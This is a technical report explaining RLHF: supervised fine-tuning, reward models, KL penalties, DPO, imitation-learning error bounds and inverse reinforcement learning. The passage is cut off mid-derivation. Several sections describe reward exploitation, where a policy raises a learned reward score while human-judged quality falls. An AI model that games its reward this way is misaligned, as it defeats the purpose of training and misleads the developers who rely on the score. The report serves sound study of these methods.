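# The RLHF pipeline and whether its supervised fine-tuning stage should also learn a reward

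## The RLHF pipeline and its two kinds of human data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns a language model that continues text into one that answers requests in the way people want. Developers begin with a pretrained model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). This model has a lot of knowledge but no particular tendency to use it helpfully. Given a question, it may produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. RLHF changes this behaviour with two kinds of data. A demonstration is a prompt paired with one example answer for the model to learn from, written by a person or a stronger model. Preference data consist of prompts with two or more answers and a judgement of which answer is better.

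In the usual pipeline, developers train the language model to imitate the demonstrations. They use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any prompt and answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Some researchers think developers should learn a reward from the demonstrations too. Their case is hard to judge without knowing how the pipeline works, so this report explains that first.

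### One prompt through the pipeline

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, list among their sample prompts a request for a short story about a bear who visits the beach and befriends a seal. Suppose a paid labeller sits down and writes that story. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the language model so that her story becomes more probable as a reply to that prompt. Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for the answer and π for the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The objective is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations *D*:

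$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{j}\log \pi(y_j\mid x, y_{<j})$$

The sum on the right runs over the tokens of the story, so the model is trained to predict each of the labeller's tokens from the prompt and the tokens she had already written. Solving this problem is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the labellers' distribution of answers to the model's. KL divergence is an average log ratio between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same outcomes, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. At its optimum, SFT therefore yields a policy that answers as the labellers would, so the quality of its answers depends on the labellers.

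Next come the comparisons. The fine-tuned model generates several bear stories of its own, and a labeller ranks them. For InstructGPT she saw between four and nine answers at a time, so that one ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. To get from pairs to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

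$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If one bear story scores a point more than another, people should prefer it 73% of the time. A gap of two points makes that 88%, and with no gap the choice is a coin toss. Developers usually build the reward model by taking a language model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and training it to give the observed choices high probability. With *y*<sub>w</sub> for the winner of a pair and *y*<sub>l</sub> for the loser, the loss is

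$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding five points to every answer to the bear prompt changes no predicted preference, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary and has to be chosen separately. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had done the same with human-written summaries in the earlier OpenAI project that InstructGPT extended. Both systems therefore use demonstrations in the reward model, but only to set the zero of its scale.

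In the last step the policy receives prompts with no human answer attached. It generates a story, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring stories more likely in small, controlled updates. These stories are on-policy samples: answers generated by the policy that is currently in training. The objective is expected reward minus a penalty:

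$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, a fixed policy that is normally the SFT model, and β controls the penalty for moving away from it. In practice, developers subtract β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) from each answer's score. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a story that the new policy makes a hundred times more probable than the reference did loses about 0.09 points. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05. Their smaller final policy, with 1.3 billion parameters, ended at a divergence of 18 from its supervised starting point. Its average penalty was therefore 0.9 points, nearly as large as the 1-point gap that corresponds to a 73% preference.

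Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. To see what happens when the second protection weakens, they trained a range of policies against one reward model with progressively smaller penalties and asked labellers to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the predicted quality kept rising while the labellers' judgements got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred. This is reward exploitation, in which the policy raises the learned reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. It is a risk with any learned reward, whatever data the reward was learned from.

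### The optimum in closed form, and DPO

The penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The optimal policy π\* multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then divides by a constant *Z*(*x*) that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model finds two bear stories equally likely and one of them scores a point higher. With β at 1, the optimal policy makes the better story 2.7 times as likely as the other; with β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. This policy is optimal because, for any policy π, the objective on a given prompt equals β log *Z*(*x*) minus β times the divergence of π from π\*, which is largest when the divergence is zero. Computing *Z*(*x*) would mean summing over every possible answer, so developers approach the optimum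 by reinforcement learning instead of calculating it directly.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round the sum. They solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model's own probabilities:

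$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons with this loss, without a separate reward model and without generating any answers during training. The quantity β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) serves as an implicit reward, which anyone can compute from the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. DPO needs a reference model, and Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model when there is one. Otherwise, they first train a reference by maximum likelihood on the winning answers, which amounts to treating half of the preference data as demonstrations.

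### Two stages or three

Authors count the stages of this pipeline differently. Ouyang and colleagues count three steps (SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning), and Rafailov and colleagues count three similar phases. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts two, SFT and preference learning, with the reward model and reinforcement learning both in the second. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes a three-stage pipeline but uses "two-stage RLHF" for reward modelling plus policy optimisation. That count excludes SFT and makes DPO a "one-stage" method. Stiennon and colleagues also start counting after SFT, but they reach three because they count collecting comparisons as a step.

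The engineering is much the same in every case, but "two-stage" includes SFT in one paper and excludes it in another. Li and colleagues divide the pipeline by the data it learns from, which is the useful division for deciding what to do with demonstrations. The term "demonstration stage" avoids the need to count stages. It means the part of the pipeline that learns from demonstrations, whether by SFT or another method.

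### What the early systems did with each kind of data

Stiennon and colleagues wanted a model that summarises Reddit posts. Their demonstrations cost them almost nothing, because Reddit users often end a long post with their own summary. After filtering, they had 123,169 posts with summaries, and they held out about 5% of these for validation. The comparisons were expensive, because the 64,832 judgements between pairs of summaries took thousands of hours of paid labelling. The results supported using RLHF on language tasks. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The feedback models did better partly because they wrote longer summaries, but after a correction for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model still beat the human summaries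 about 65% of the time.

This result is weaker evidence for the value of comparisons over demonstrations than it looks, though people often cite it as proof. The supervised models imitated whatever Reddit users had written. A fair test would have spent the same labelling hours on high-quality summaries and fine-tuned on those, which Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford. The experiment therefore compares cheap demonstrations with expensive judgements, and an unknown share of the gap comes from the difference in spending.

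By the counts in the appendix to their paper, roughly 28,200 of the 64,700 comparisons used to train the final reward model, or 44%, were between a Reddit user's summary and a model's. The model learned to copy human summaries of this kind during supervised fine-tuning, but they informed the reward only after a labeller had judged them.

InstructGPT extended the method to general requests, mostly submitted by customers through OpenAI's public interface. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The SFT training set paired 12,725 prompts, most of them written by the contractors, with demonstrations. They ranked responses to 33,207 prompts, and the reinforcement learning step used another 31,144 prompts without human labels. The final models' training objective also included the log-likelihood of pretraining text, because RLHF without this term had made the models worse on some public benchmarks.

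Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had started from. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points). That figure combines the effects of both kinds of data. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model is a better measure of what comparisons add to imitation. It corresponds to a gap of almost exactly one point on the Bradley–Terry scale.

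Ouyang and colleagues also used the reward model to pick their SFT checkpoint. They trained the SFT models for 16 passes over the demonstrations. The models began to overfit after one pass by the usual measure, the log-likelihood of held-out demonstrations, but further passes kept improving both reward-model scores and human ratings. The researchers made their final selection by reward-model score because they found that it predicted human preference better than the held-out loss did. The models selected this way were the supervised baselines for InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning started from a separate SFT run of two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in, and for that run the researchers used the losses to make their choices.

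So even in the original example, SFT was not entirely independent of rewards. Its own objective was a poor guide to how long to train, and a score learned from comparisons was a better one.

### Recent open recipes

Pipelines have since grown longer, and much of their reward now comes from automatic checks of correctness, such as a unit test for a program or a match with the known answer to a mathematics problem. A score from such a check is called a verifiable reward, and it needs no reward model.

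The most radical use of it came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained a model called R1-Zero without SFT (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The researchers omitted SFT because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They took a pretrained model and had it generate 16 answers to each question. An answer earned reward for a correct result and for putting its reasoning and result inside the required markers. The algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average of its group of 16 and made the better-than-average answers more likely. Accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers still used a tiny KL penalty (β = 0.001), but they replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty kept R1-Zero close to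 its own recent versions rather than to a model of how people answer.

R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason without demonstrations where answers are checkable, at least if the pretrained model is strong. But it was not a good assistant, because its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore used demonstrations to train the released model, R1. Training began with SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, SFT on a broader set, and a second round of reinforcement learning. Only the last round used a reward model for helpfulness, which was fitted to 66,000 comparisons. DeepSeek limited its use to the final 400 of that round's 1,700 steps because longer use led to reward exploitation. An earlier DeepSeek model had made the comparisons, so they were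 not direct human feedback.

Other open recipes also start with SFT. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the family's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on about 2.3 million demonstrations from two other language models, then on about 200,000 pairs in DPO.

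*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Amazon, describes eight successive stages: SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for coding and for following instructions, then three stages for agents that use tools, and finally a stage called RLHF. The team ordered the stages largely by how easily a policy could game the reward, so the preference reward comes last, where it has the least time to do harm. NVIDIA also kept RLHF as a separate last round of reinforcement learning in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), but for the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) it ran RLHF and verifiable rewards together, sending each answer to a checker or a reward model depending on the task.

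SFT remains a major stage in the Amazon recipe, even though seven stages follow it. The SFT mixture holds 9.01 million examples, some 700 times as many as InstructGPT's, all from public datasets and many generated by other models. The model scored 90.8% on AIME 2025 after SFT alone and 88.3% after all the later stages. Reinforcement learning helped on other tasks. The instruction-following stage raised the score on IFBench, a test of precise constraints, from 63.8% to 77.8%, and the final RLHF stage raised the win rate in creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. Chang and colleagues conclude that SFT builds capability rather than just preparing the model for later stages. This is partly a judgement from experience, since they did not run the later stages from a weaker SFT model for comparison at each step, but the AIME figures are hard to explain otherwise.

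### Why only comparisons get a reward model

Across all these systems, the demonstration stage has become enormous, but developers still train the model to copy the demonstrations token by token. Correctness checks and comparisons, by contrast, both supply a reward. Comparisons do so either through a reward model or implicitly through DPO.

The obvious reason to train the reward model on comparisons is that the Bradley–Terry loss needs a winner and a loser, and a demonstration comes with no loser. Liu and colleagues add that people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. These reasons explain why developers collect comparisons, but not what they should do with demonstrations that somebody has already paid for or that a stronger model can generate by the million.

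Li and colleagues doubt that the lack of a rejected answer is a good enough reason to train a reward model on comparisons but not on demonstrations. The labeller who wrote the bear story was also expressing a view about what a good answer looks like, and robotics and control have established methods for inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour alone.

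## What supervised fine-tuning learns by imitation

Whether developers should infer a reward from demonstrations depends partly on what they already gain by imitating them. SFT raises the average log-probability of the demonstrators' answers, and an identity shows why this is the same as reducing a KL divergence. Write *p*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the demonstrators answer prompt *x* with *y*. For any policy π,

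$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\log p(y\mid x)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Training cannot change the first term on the right, which depends only on how much the demonstrators vary. The left side can therefore rise only if the KL divergence from the demonstrators to the policy falls. Even when the model cannot reproduce the demonstrators exactly, SFT with unlimited data still finds the policy with the smallest divergence among those the model can represent.

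### Forward and reverse divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. SFT minimises the forward divergence, KL(*p* ‖ π), which averages log(*p*/π) over the demonstrators' answers. The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ *p*), averages log(π/*p*) over the policy's own answers. Minimising either one gives the same policy if the model can match the demonstrators perfectly, but can give very different policies if it cannot.

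Take the request for a bear story again. Suppose labellers write a funny story half the time and a gentle one half the time, except that they botch 1% of their stories. Suppose also that the model is too limited to copy this pattern and has to settle for one of two policies:

| | Funny | Gentle | Botched | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
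| Broad policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Narrow policy | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The broad policy scores better on forward KL, even though a third of its stories are bad. The narrow policy scores badly because it almost never writes the gentle story, which labellers write half the time. If it gave that story zero probability, its forward KL would be infinite. The narrow policy scores better on reverse KL, despite neglecting the gentle story, because it rarely writes a bad one. It is also the better choice for a user who wants one good bear story.

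The reinforcement learning step of RLHF uses the reverse direction, since maximising the penalised reward amounts to minimising the divergence of π from the optimal policy π\*. Developers cannot simply switch SFT to the reverse direction, because they would need to know how probable the policy's own answers are under *p*, and demonstrations are only samples from *p*. Methods that train against the model's own samples try to avoid this requirement.

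### No penalty for bad answers

The SFT loss does not measure the quality of answers that the demonstrators did not give. At each position, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step raises the demonstrated token's score and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability, so a good synonym and a factual error that were equally likely are lowered by the same amount. Because all tokens share the model's parameters, making one answer more likely can also make similar answers more likely, including bad ones.

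*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) reports a small experiment in which a 350-million-parameter model was fine-tuned on only the chosen answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with paired answers. The log-probability of the rejected answers rose along with that of the chosen ones, and some rejected answers ended up more likely than their chosen counterparts. The rise is unsurprising because both answers in a pair reply to the same prompt in much the same style, so a model that learns to sound like an assistant should assign both a higher probability. It is more worrying that the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers remained so close.

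Hong and colleagues' remedy, ORPO, adds a term to the SFT loss that raises the odds of the chosen answer relative to those of the rejected one. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 won 48.4% of the time after SFT, 50.6% after SFT and DPO, and 71.8% after ORPO. The baselines may have been weak, since Llama-2 trained with the same SFT and DPO recipe produced answers that the researchers could not evaluate. ORPO also needs rejected answers, which a set of demonstrations does not include.

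### Compounding error

So far we have treated an answer as a single choice, but a language model makes hundreds of choices to write one. At each step, the state is the prompt and the tokens so far, and the action is adding the next token. SFT is an instance of what researchers in control and robotics call behaviour cloning, which is learning to predict an expert's next action from the state.

A well-known weakness of cloning is that the model is trained to predict the next token of text the demonstrator wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. If it makes a mistake in a proof, it must continue from text that no demonstrator would have written, and its training gives it little guidance on how to recover. A self-driving car trained by cloning can drift off the road in the same way, because a good driver's demonstrations contain few examples of steering back from the edge.

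A classical bound shows how bad this can get. Suppose an answer has *T* tokens, each of which can cost between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always makes the same choice in the same state. Let ε<sub>t</sub> be the probability that the policy disagrees with the demonstrator at position *t* when it is continuing the demonstrator's own text, and let ε be the average of these probabilities. Now let both write an answer to the same prompt. Their texts are identical until the first disagreement, so the chance that this happens at position *t* is at most ε<sub>t</sub>. After that, the policy may do as badly as possible on each of the *T* − *t* + 1 tokens from *t* onwards. With *J* for expected total cost and π<sup>E</sup> for the demonstrator,

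$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{E})\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\;=\;T^{2}\epsilon$$

Ross and Bagnell proved this bound in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that growth with the square of the length really can occur. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

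$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}$$

Each term is the probability that token *t* is wrong, in a process where one error makes the tokens after it wrong until a second error reverses the effect. With 500 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, a policy would produce an average of 0.5 wrong tokens if it always continued from correct text, but about 92 when it continues from its own.

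The derivation counts disagreements, whereas SFT minimises log loss. The bound still applies because the probability of choosing a different token, 1 − π, is never greater than −log π, as *Projected Distillation* (2026) notes. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies the same argument to language models that browse the web, where a wrong click can lead to a page the teacher never visited.

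Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, which runs the current policy, asks the expert what to do in each state it reaches, adds the answers to the dataset and trains again. The extra cost then grows as *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to it if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a car, *u* is often small because a good driver can steer back. For a language model, labellers would have to take over the model's half-finished answers, including the bad ones, and repeat this as the model changes. That is much more work than collecting finished answers once.

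### When length does not matter

For years, researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to distrust plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the problem came from analysing the wrong loss. They proved that cloning with log loss, which is what SFT does, can avoid any penalty for length under three assumptions:

1. The class of policies that the learner can represent, Π, contains the expert.
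2. The total reward for an answer never exceeds a limit *R* that does not depend on length. One overall score for each answer satisfies this.
3. The complexity of the class does not grow with length. This is usually reasonable if the model uses the same parameters at every position, as language models do.

With *n* demonstrations from a deterministic expert, and *J* now standing for expected total reward, the learned policy π̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

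$$J(\pi^{E})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Length does not appear in this bound because the log loss of an answer is the negative log-probability of the whole text, so minimising it estimates the distribution over whole texts. The chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in an answer is then at most of order log|Π|/*n*, however long the answer is. One departure can lose the whole reward, *R*, but no more. Ross and colleagues' argument remains valid, but under these assumptions longer demonstrations also contain more to learn from, so the average error per token falls as they get longer. If every token earns its own reward, then *R* equals *T* and the shortfall grows in proportion to length instead of its square.

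The guarantee is weaker when the expert does not always give the same answer, as is true of people. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so cutting it to a tenth can take a hundred times as many demonstrations instead of ten times. If each token also earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues proved that in this worst case, even having an expert answer questions during training does not help.

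Their experiments fit the theory fairly well. A simulated walking robot and a policy for the Atari game Beamrider, both trained by cloning, fell no further behind their experts as episodes became longer. But in a language-like task, where a small transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, the model fell further behind its expert as sequences became longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert policy, which must be more complex to close longer sequences, so the third assumption fails.

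For a chatbot, an overall score is a natural way to value an answer, and the model shares its parameters across positions. The first assumption, however, is doubtful, because a labeller may look up information unavailable to the model, and developers often train small models on answers from much larger ones.

### When the model cannot represent the expert

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the first assumption fails. It measures error by squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√*p* − √π)², which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that don't overlap. Even when some policy in the class comes close to the expert, log loss can select one whose error is larger by a factor proportional to the length of the text. No objective that adds up losses token by token can avoid this in general.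 A different estimator could keep the factor constant, but it takes too much computation to use in practice.

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how this happens even with unlimited data. Answers consist of *T* tokens, each 0 or 1, and the model has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. For almost every prompt, the expert tosses a fair coin for each token, which θ = 0 reproduces exactly. For one prompt in *T*, the expert outputs only ones. Raising θ to 1 increases the model's probability of a one on that prompt from 50% to 73% at each token, but it also slightly biases the model's choice between 0 and 1 on all the other prompts.

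Let *T* be 10,000. When θ rises from 0 to 1, the rare case adds 0.38 to the average log-likelihood per prompt, because the gain adds up over all 10,000 of its tokens. The ordinary prompts subtract only 0.125, so maximum likelihood gives θ = 1. This doesn't help in the rare case, because even with a 73% chance of a one at each token, the model will practically never write 10,000 ones in a row. Ordinary answers now contain 25 too many ones on average, which is half a standard deviation. The squared Hellinger error rises from at most 0.0002 to about 0.06.

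Jiang and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm for simple models of this type that reduces the factor from order *T* to order √*T*. Under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, they proved that no efficient method can do better in general if it must return a model from the same class. All these results depend on how one measures error. If the aim is a small KL divergence, log loss has the right target, as *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) emphasises. But users care about the quality of answers, and a rare failure that dominates the KL divergence may matter very little to them.

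### Many correct answers

Most requests have a vast number of acceptable answers. A correct proof stays correct if the writer changes the wording or the order of two steps, and a user needs only one correct proof. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that SFT's objective is therefore harder than it needs to be, because it trains the model to reproduce the demonstrator's whole distribution of answers when one good answer would be enough.

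Joshi and colleagues treat the whole answer as one action and compare two assumptions a learner might make. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known, limited class Π. If so, maximum likelihood works well, with a shortfall of order log|Π|/*m* after *m* correct demonstrations. The alternative is that the reward that defines correctness belongs to a known, limited class, while the demonstrator may choose among correct answers in any way. They consider this more realistic, because what makes a proof correct is easier to model than how particular students write proofs. When demonstrations are always correct, it is also a strictly weaker assumption.

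Under the second assumption, likelihood training can fail badly. Suppose that for a single prompt, 100 answers are correct by standard A and 101 by standard B, but only one answer, *y*\*, is correct by both. B is the true standard, and the demonstrator always answers *y*\*. The learner chooses between policies A and B, each of which picks uniformly at random from the answers that are correct by its standard. Policy A gives *y*\* a probability of 1/100 and policy B gives it 1/101, so maximum likelihood selects A however many demonstrations there are. Policy A is correct only 1% of the time, whereas always repeating *y*\* would be correct every time.

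The mistake comes from representing a standard of correctness as a policy that chooses evenly among the correct answers. Allowing every policy that gives only correct answers does not solve the problem. Suppose the possible answers are 0 and 1, the demonstrator always answers 0, and the learner does not know whether 1 is also correct. A policy that answers 0 on every training prompt and 1 on every other prompt maximizes the likelihood of the training data, even if 1 is always wrong.

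These counterexamples are only limited evidence about language models. A real network can learn to repeat *y*\*, and one trained only on zeros is unlikely to start answering 1 on new prompts. Joshi and colleagues have shown that likelihood alone does not guarantee good answers, so SFT must also rely on the network's inductive biases and on what it learned in pretraining.

Their alternative learner works with the candidate rewards directly. It gives each of them a weight of 1, then repeats four steps:

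1. It receives a prompt and gives the answer with the most support, where support is the total weight of the rewards that count the answer as correct.
2. It sees the demonstrator's answer but does not find out whether its own was correct.
3. It discards every reward that counts the demonstration as wrong.
4. It doubles the weight of every reward that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer.

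The doubling hedges against the learner's answer being wrong. Because the learner gave the answer with the most support, the rewards that step 3 discards weigh at least as much as step 4 adds, so the total weight never rises. Each real mistake doubles the weight of the true reward. After *M* mistakes this weight is 2<sup>M</sup>, which cannot exceed the starting total, so *M* is at most log<sub>2</sub> of the number of candidates. With a million candidate rewards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. In both counterexamples it makes none, since it chooses the answer that every candidate accepts. A softer version of the update handles demonstrators who are sometimes wrong.

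The method never selects a single reward. Joshi and colleagues argue that demonstrations alone may not be enough to recover a good reward model, even where they are enough to learn a good policy. The method is computationally hard to use because a direct implementation keeps a weight for every candidate, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward model. Joshi and colleagues did not test the method on language models and leave a practical version to future work.

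### Generalisation compared with reinforcement learning

The theory does not settle how well real models perform on tasks outside their training data. In 2025, Chu and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. They found that reinforcement learning worked better on unfamiliar versions of the tasks, and summarized the result as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Later studies often had similar results. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found reinforcement learning consistently better than SFT for translating legal texts, and cites an experiment on medical questions in which reinforcement learning was 8 points more accurate outside the training distribution. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) tested new combinations of familiar elements and found that models trained with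 reinforcement learning avoided copying frequent patterns from the training data.

Other researchers suspected that earlier comparisons were unfair to SFT. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained for a relatively short time, and that other comparisons used demonstrations of uneven quality or small, early models.

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the amount and source of the data explain the difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on mathematics problems and then tested it on mathematics and twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward raised its average score from 42.7 to 50.9 in mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the other tasks. For SFT, they first used one correct answer per problem, about 15,000 in all. The answers came from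 either a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, or the model they had just trained with reinforcement learning. Both versions did about as well as reinforcement learning in mathematics but worse on the other tasks.

SFT on answers from the stronger model gave worse results outside mathematics than SFT on the other set. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, the model scored 9.2 before any training, 1.1 after SFT on the stronger model's answers, 19.4 after SFT on the other set, and 45.7 after reinforcement learning. Guessing would score far higher than 1.1, so the model had probably stopped giving its answers in the required format. At least part of the difference in "generalisation" on this test may therefore be a difference in format.

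Hou and colleagues then matched the amount of data. Reinforcement learning had generated eight answers to each problem, while SFT had used one. With about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, SFT came close to reinforcement learning on the other reasoning tasks. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match the total number generated, made SFT as good or better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the incorrect answers helped because many of them contain correct intermediate steps. Larger datasets also included more of the rarer ways of solving a problem, which helped on other tasks. SFT on the best mixture, with 90% of its answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B, beat reinforcement learning.

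This is good evidence that SFT does not inevitably memorise. It is weaker evidence that developers can do without reinforcement learning, because nine-tenths of the best demonstrations came from a model already trained with it. Both methods also relied on checking whether answers were correct. Reinforcement learning used the check as its reward, and SFT used it to sort the answers. There is no such check for a bear story, so any reward would have to come from the demonstrations or from further human judgements.

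## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward and an algorithm looks for a policy that earns a lot of it. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the developer starts with examples of an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour is optimal, or at least likely. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) proposed using IRL to teach a machine a skill from an expert's demonstrations and to work out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

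A reward may apply more widely than a copy of the behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. For example, you can't tell from a record of how someone drives to work how she would drive to the airport, but it would help to know that she likes motorways and hates left turns.

Text generation fits this framework easily because only the reward is unknown. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that the environment is completely known, since it only appends each new token to the text. A robot, by contrast, has to learn how the world responds to its movements.

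### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell saw that many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations. If every action earns zero, every behaviour is optimal, so a reward of zero explains any set of demonstrations but teaches the learner nothing. The same is true of any other constant reward. They proposed choosing, from all the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal, one that separates that policy as far as possible from others. This rule alone favours ever larger rewards, so lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add a cap on the reward.

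The KL penalty used in RLHF removes part of the ambiguity. With the penalty, the optimal policy for a constant reward is the reference model, so a constant no longer explains every behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains ambiguous for a closely related objective, in which the agent maximises its reward plus an entropy bonus with weight λ. Such an agent gives every action some probability and better actions more. Suppose we know its policy π perfectly. Then for any function *v* of the state, the following reward produces exactly that policy:

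$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big]$$

Here *s*′ is the next state and γ is the discount on future rewards. The function *v* is the total value the agent can expect from a state onwards. We cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an action is attractive for its immediate reward or for the value of the state it leads to, so any *v* is consistent with the behaviour.

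For text, set γ to 1, let *v* be zero once the answer is complete, and add up the rewards of all the tokens. Each *v*(*s*′) cancels against the *v*(*s*) of the following step, which leaves

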